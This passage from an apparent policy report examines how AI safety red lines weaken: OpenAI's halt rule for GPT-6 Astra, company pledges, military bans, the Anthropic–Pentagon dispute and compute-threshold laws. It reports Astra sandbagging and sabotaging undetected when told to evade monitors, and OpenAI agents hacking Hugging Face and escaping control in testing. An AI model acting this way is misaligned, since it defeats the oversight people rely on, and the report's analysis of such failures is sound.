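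### Whether OpenAI followed its own wording

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at Critical cyber ability until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. The 2025 framework contains no exception for safety work, unlike the 2023 version. It also doesn't define "further development", which on a natural reading includes training Astra.

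OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the halt lasts only until the company specifies a standard, so work that met a new standard could continue. But OpenAI has not published the date it finalised one. On 7 August it was "implementing" stricter controls, and by 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. This defence doesn't cover any Astra training that ran between the first warning and the completion of the standard.

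The second defence is that OpenAI did not formally declare Astra Critical until 1 September, by which time the new safeguards were in place. The framework distinguishes between a model that has reached Critical and one that may be about to. For the latter it requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI added. But this defence would make the halt very easy to avoid. A company could leave the result at "cannot rule out" while it wrote the standard, then declare that the model had crossed the threshold once a halt would no longer have any effect. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed its declaration for this reason, and it spent those weeks gathering more test results. However, the large run restarted four days before the declaration, and the framework's wording gave the company no reason to declare sooner.

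The standard for Critical models should have existed earlier. The framework lists practices for High models over several pages but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. This was not a firm promise, but OpenAI still reached its top threshold without the rules it had planned to have. Similarly, shortly before reaching one safety level, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next.

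Because OpenAI wrote the standard late, it could address gaps in monitoring that the Hugging Face incident had just exposed and that an older standard might have missed. But it also decided what would count as safe enough when it had a finished model waiting. Karnofsky argues that companies should choose tests early, before they know which result they would prefer, and his argument applies equally to safeguards. OpenAI described its new requirements in blog posts, partly through examples, and never published a result that would have prevented Astra's release.

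OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall. Both points are relevant, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result. But monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI relied on when it decided to release Astra, and outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "sufficiently minimize" how much weaker monitoring could have become before OpenAI would have decided against release.

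OpenAI's announcement that it would rewrite the framework is weaker evidence of erosion. The timing is suspicious, but the incident had given the company new evidence about the danger, and the measures it described in August added to the framework's requirements. It had not removed anything from the text. The threshold slowed the company but was too loosely defined to stop it. OpenAI probably met its duty to add safeguards during development, but it has not shown that it met its duty to halt.

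### Who checked OpenAI's judgement

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision under the framework. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision. On 7 August OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, but the framework gave none of them a veto.

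OpenAI had also just reorganised the staff who assess these risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, separate leaders oversee separate risks, and the dispute is over whether they still amount to a team.

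The 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team specific duties, including a monthly report to leadership and the board. The 2025 framework assigns no duties to the team by name, so breaking it up would not have violated the policy. The reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from noticing the change in Astra's abilities within days. The reorganisation's effect on the later judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess, because that judgement depended on combining evidence about cyber abilities, alignment and security.

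Independent checks expanded after the release. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce would review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

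Some of the terms give the assessors real independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

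Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called the pledge an "overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments did not yet exist and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that their access fell short of the pledge.

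The scope of the work matters more for the red line than access to messages. None of the four decides whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are good enough for release. They could expose a bad decision by OpenAI, perhaps months later, but they can't prevent one.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May it published a separate document explaining how its practices met new laws in California and the European Union, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of every large reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The company offered initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify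 them. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. It has also called for shared standards on when the whole industry should slow down or stop.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to announce new models, including GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The rewrite would be a correction if it defined the safeguards a Critical model needs in terms outsiders could check, and required a halt whenever OpenAI could not rule out that a model was Critical. It would be erosion if it replaced "halt" with the partial pause of August 2026 and left the company as much room as before to judge which safeguards are sufficient.

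## Pledges to pause and bans on military use, compared across companies

In addition to the promise to halt in its own framework, OpenAI joined fifteen other companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 in signing voluntary commitments that included a promise to stop in extreme cases.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

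The text makes no exception for competitors' actions. But each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on "other relevant risk factors", which could include the models its competitors have already released. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. It can therefore keep the promise by moving the threshold. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has done so.

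In December 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve companies. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. The six original signatories not in the comparison were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July.

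Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. They also found that companies generally failed to specify which capabilities would make them pause. The scores measure how complete a framework is on paper, so a company with a low score might still pause when it mattered.

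### How Google DeepMind and Meta tied their limits to rivals

Google DeepMind's first framework, published a few days before the Seoul summit, made a pause only one of the company's options if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The company could put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind added that some safeguards would do little for society unless every relevant developer used them. Its adoption of the framework's protocols might therefore depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless, and announce the change, before it can use its rival clause, but Google DeepMind set itself no such conditions. Version 3.0 added a comparison to competitors' models, which gave Google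 DeepMind another way to take rivals into account.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, sounded firmer. Meta pledged to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level if it couldn't reduce the risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. A model that helped someone make a weapon would not reach it if that person could have made the weapon with existing tools.

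This is a test of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. A good argument for the test is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of something useful. But the test becomes a problem when every company reasons this way.

Suppose the best model on the market gives a novice a 4 percent chance of making a biological weapon, and each company will release a new model only if it adds no more than 2 percentage points. If five releases by various companies each add the full 2 points, the chance rises to 14 percent. That is above the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggested as a reading of "substantial", yet every company has kept to its rule. If the companies had measured against a baseline fixed before the first release, the second release would have broken the rule, because it raised the chance to 8 percent,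 4 points above where it started. If the models have downloadable weights, no company can lower the baseline again.

### Four weakened pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

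The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers are prominent advocates with similar concerns. These views could well have lowered the grades, which rest heavily on judgement. Missing information may also have lowered some grades, since the four companies that did not answer the survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

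These objections apply less to the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. But the finding groups together very different changes. Anthropic removed its central promise, OpenAI kept the word "halt" but added a clause about rivals, and Google DeepMind loosened a promise that had never been absolute. The evidence also ends two months before OpenAI paused work on Astra and almost six months before Anthropic delayed its next model, so the index is better evidence of what companies promise than of what they do.

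One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". None of the four companies has announced such a plan, though Anthropic's policy has a procedure for going ahead largely because competitors are dangerous too.

### From broad military bans to narrow ones

The same four companies once had red lines against military uses of their technology, or at least the most dangerous ones. These bans avoided most of the ambiguity in capability thresholds, because a company can identify a military customer without laboratory trials. All four companies narrowed or dropped their bans within about two years.

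| Date | Company | What it changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | Bans on developing weapons and harming people |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence | Bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models | The ban for most other users |
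| February 2025 | Google | Dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | A general promise to respect international law and human rights |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | Several bans, including on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

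OpenAI and Google each removed the main prohibition in a single edit, while Anthropic moved in stages. Google published its change on the same day as version 2.0 of its safety framework. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. That is a reason to want military customers, but not evidence that AI weapons had become less dangerous. The bans eroded by this report's definition, although a company may also honestly change its mind about whether helping an army is wrong.

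### An ultimatum over two restrictions

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to give up most of them, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

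Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the company's restrictions on surveillance and weapons. He thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

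Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while the restrictions were in place.

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

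The penalty went beyond the loss of one contract. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

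### The government's case

The government's broadest argument is that elected leaders and the law should determine how the country fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them.

The government also made a narrower argument about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, which made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its red lines. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because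 a commander may not have time to wait for a supplier's answer.

Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. It also said it had no objection to the operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon so before the government imposed any penalty.

### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper hearing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's behaviour also seemed inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close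 here". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second designation remained in effect because it rested on a different law that only the federal appeals court in Washington could review. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

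On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. It reasoned that even if Anthropic couldn't reach an installed model, the military would need new versions, which Anthropic shaped through training. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

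Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive or subversive acts, not for a company that openly enforces its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

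The theory of time inconsistency suggests that an outside body with the power to impose penalties can help a company keep its promises. In this case, the government used such power to penalize a company for refusing to drop a limit. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to write similar limits into their contracts.

### Whether plain bans hold better

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the promise to pause, on the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Within 48 hours, its leadership had given up one red line and accepted severe penalties to keep two others. The line it gave up depended on contested tests and required more as models improved, while the two it kept were short prohibitions that most people can understand. This fits Schelling's argument that "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas".

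It also fits the slicing model, in which a defender resists a demand for everything at once but accepts a series of small demands. Hegseth set a deadline and demanded that Anthropic give in completely, so nobody at the company could treat acceptance as a minor edit.

The broader bans are evidence against this explanation. "No military use" is about as plain as a prohibition can be, and OpenAI deleted it without facing any ultimatum. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was also plain, and it had lasted almost seven years. Both companies dropped their bans once they wanted customers the bans excluded. Anthropic probably cared most about its two restrictions, since it kept them after conceding most of the others. It resisted at that point, although the slicing model would predict that a defender who had given up so much would let the rest go. This suggests that Anthropic had never valued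 all its restrictions equally.

The two kinds of red line also differ in what a company achieves by keeping one when its competitors don't. A pause by one developer may do little to reduce the danger if others carry on, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance avoids taking part in it whatever its competitors do. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which may have made Anthropic's refusal less effective. The refusal still served a purpose for people who objected to taking part.

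Anthropic would also have found it hard to retreat quietly. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on these subjects in a widely read essay in January, and news coverage followed the negotiations closely. After the designation, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Many people already opposed domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while few customers or staff had demanded that Anthropic stop training its next model. By Snyder and Borghard's reasoning, people were therefore more likely to punish a retreat on surveillance and weapons than one on pausing.

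Expected losses may also have mattered. When Amodei refused, Anthropic knew it could lose its government work and some business from contractors. If it had paused development for a long time, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. Anthropic could challenge the penalty in court, but it could not recover time lost in a pause that way.

A single dispute can't distinguish between these explanations, because the type of line, the speed of the pressure, the audience and the likely losses all differed. It is evidence against the idea that companies abandon every safety limit when keeping it becomes expensive. But Anthropic couldn't check what the military did with Claude, so the dispute shows only that the company kept the wording in its contract.

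The two surviving restrictions may not stay clear-cut either, because they depend on how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass" and how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being fully autonomous. Amodei defended the weapons restriction partly by pointing to the limits of what "today's technology can safely and reliably do". That reason will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic will have to decide how reliable a fully autonomous weapon must be before allowing it.

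## Capability and compute thresholds written into law

Anthropic can decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be before it drops a restriction. A law can take such decisions away from a company, or leave them with the company and require it to be open about them. The American state laws passed so far mostly do the second.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages. For example, a first run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and further training of 3 × 10^25 add up to 1.1 × 10^26.

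The main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, and must comply with it. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and it must not make misleading statements about whether it has followed its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation.

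The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Information available only from other AI models still counts, which makes the definition firmer on this point than the company policies that measure a model against its competitors.

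### Open weakening remains legal

Suppose a company changes its biological-weapons threshold from "a substantial chance of succeeding" to "reliably succeeding". SB 53 requires it to publish the change and give a reason, which addresses a problem Zhu found, that companies often fail to mention such edits. But the law sets no standard for the reason, so citing "clarity" might be enough. The company doesn't have to show that the danger has decreased or adopt an equally strict replacement, and nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

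The company might not even have to announce the change before releasing the model. On a plain reading, it could rewrite the threshold on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and explain the change on 1 April. The attorney general could argue that the old text was binding until the company published the new one. The company would also have to summarise its risk assessment at release, which would make it hard to hide the test results completely.

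SB 53 therefore allows a company to withdraw a safety commitment, but prohibits it from publishing a strict policy and quietly ignoring it. The $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and most leading developers earn far more. A court case might do more damage by exposing the company's records.

The law may also encourage companies to make vague promises such as "we may consider delaying," which are very hard to break, instead of "we will halt," which a court can now enforce. Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so when it dropped its promise to pause, two months later, it was changing the voluntary document.

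California's legislature had tried to set a firmer limit with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. Its successor, SB 53, was narrower, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it too.

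### New York's law lost its limit before taking effect

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like the one Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

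The amended law closely follows California's and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also changes who counts as a large developer. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the original bill used a training cost of more than $100 million, whereas the final version uses California's revenue test. A start-up that spent $150 million on training but had no revenue would therefore escape the heavier duties.

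Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable, because "unreasonable risk" is as open to argument as "substantial" help with a weapon. But lawmakers could have defined the limit more precisely instead of removing it.

New York does go further than California in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. Regulators could use that power to tighten the requirements without waiting for the legislature, but their successors could relax them just as easily.

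### Two compute thresholds

SB 53's figure of 10^26 came from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies training a model above that threshold to tell the federal government about the training, their security and their safety test results. It did not require them to stop training, and the Commerce Department could change the number.

President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second order three days later described the change as removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Neither order included evidence that models above the 10^26 threshold were less dangerous than Biden's officials had thought, so the revocation was not a correction. It ended the requirement with one signature rather than eroding it in small steps.

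The 10^26 threshold survived into both California and New York law. Nothing about AI changes suddenly at that number, but it had already become a focal point. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also amend the threshold, partly because better training methods let developers get more from the same compute,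 but the European Parliament or the member states can block the amendment.

This arrangement comes closer to the outside body needed to counter time inconsistency. The Commission doesn't sell models, and it can correct the threshold in public without the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. But the Commission still considers industry's interests. In November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus" of amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption or delay enforcement of the duties attached to it.

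### The first big incident fell outside SB 53

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state considered the attack to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the company did not have to report it. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. So a rule meant to give early warning did not cover an escape that had done limited damage. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho's outlet that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

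OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would not cover an attack confined to the developer's own computers, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models evading internal controls.

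California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the further charge that the company obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

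No court has tested these allegations yet. But the older laws let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which SB 53 does not. They also don't depend on a threshold that a company can stay just below. Their disadvantage is that a company learns what the law required only after something has gone wrong.

Xinhua reports that California has since adopted two laws, signed in September, that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Auditors could help establish whether a company followed its framework, but these laws don't give them a say in whether the framework is strict enough.

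### Restraint without a published line

The strongest government action of 2026 involved no published threshold. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them only on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

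A company can't gradually approach a limit without knowing where it is, and after June a developer had good reason to consult the government early. The episode also shows that a government that wants to stop a release can do so quickly, even while the company is earning money from the model.

But nobody outside the government can tell whether an unpublished standard has weakened. If officials allow a model in December that they would have stopped in June, outsiders have no earlier text to compare with the decision. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. A secret standard also makes it easier for officials to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable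 and Troubling*, supports a power to block models immediately but calls the government's use of it against Anthropic's Fable 5 "terrible" and ad hoc. He argues that this use damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

### Who would hold the line in Congress's proposals

Pressure for binding federal rules grew after the summer's incidents. A coalition of organisations asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards, in a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). OpenAI also called for mandatory national requirements based on capability. Yet leading AI executives met Trump at the end of September to endorse an approach favouring self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

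*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a marked change since July, when sponsors promoted the first version of the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

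| Proposal | Who sets the limit | How it could loosen |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Mostly the companies, because the bill has no binding federal safety standards; the regulator can block a dangerous model | A company revises its own standards, or the regulator chooses not to act |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, which must approve an advanced model before release | The regulator approves models it would once have refused |
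| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government, which could place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | The government relaxes those limits or is slow to set them; most measures would take 18 months to start |

The proposals differ most in what happens when the regulator does not act. The FRONTIER Act allows a model to be released unless the government intervenes, while the MONITOR Act requires government approval before release, the kind of barrier Maass prefers. But even under licensing, a regulator that judges each model against the last one it approved could drift far from its original standard over a long series of modest improvements.

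All three also rely on a department that answers to the president. A new administration couldn't repeal a statute with one signature, the way Trump revoked Biden's order, but it could appoint officials who rarely used their powers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override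 some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act. They also objected that developers could pay the independent evaluators, who would need no licence. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

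Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that the draft translated ideas the company had advocated for months but didn't include everything it wanted. He argued that because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use it. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states kept an important role. He also said the damage threshold came directly from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

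Cimino's concern about abuse has some basis, since the government had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. Mowshowitz accepts that the danger is real but thinks the draft gives it too much weight. Some AI accidents could be irreversible, so he wants the government to be able to stop a model first and defend its decision in court afterwards. He also sees the damage threshold as a political compromise from a time when safety advocates had less influence and could not cite an example like Hugging Face.

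The defence based on California law is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 and Anthropic's draft use the same figures for different purposes. SB 53 uses 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a company must assess and plan for, and the risk need only be "foreseeable and material". Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a release only if it showed that harm on that scale was imminent.

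## Naval limits between the world wars

The compute thresholds in AI law date back only to 2023. Numerical limits on warships lasted from 1922 to 1939, long enough for navies to build up to them, find ways around them, cheat on them and eventually agree to raise them.

### What the treaties limited

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in bore. Cruisers, which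 were smaller and faster, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but each country could build as many as it liked.

The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but no fuel, so that navies whose ships had to carry fuel across an ocean would be less disadvantaged. No ship was ever in this condition (Naval Gazing, 2018).

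In London in 1930, the five powers agreed to build almost no new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on smaller warships, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The United States could have 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Destroyers, submarines and cruisers with smaller guns each had a separate tonnage limit.

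### How navies adapted to the ceilings

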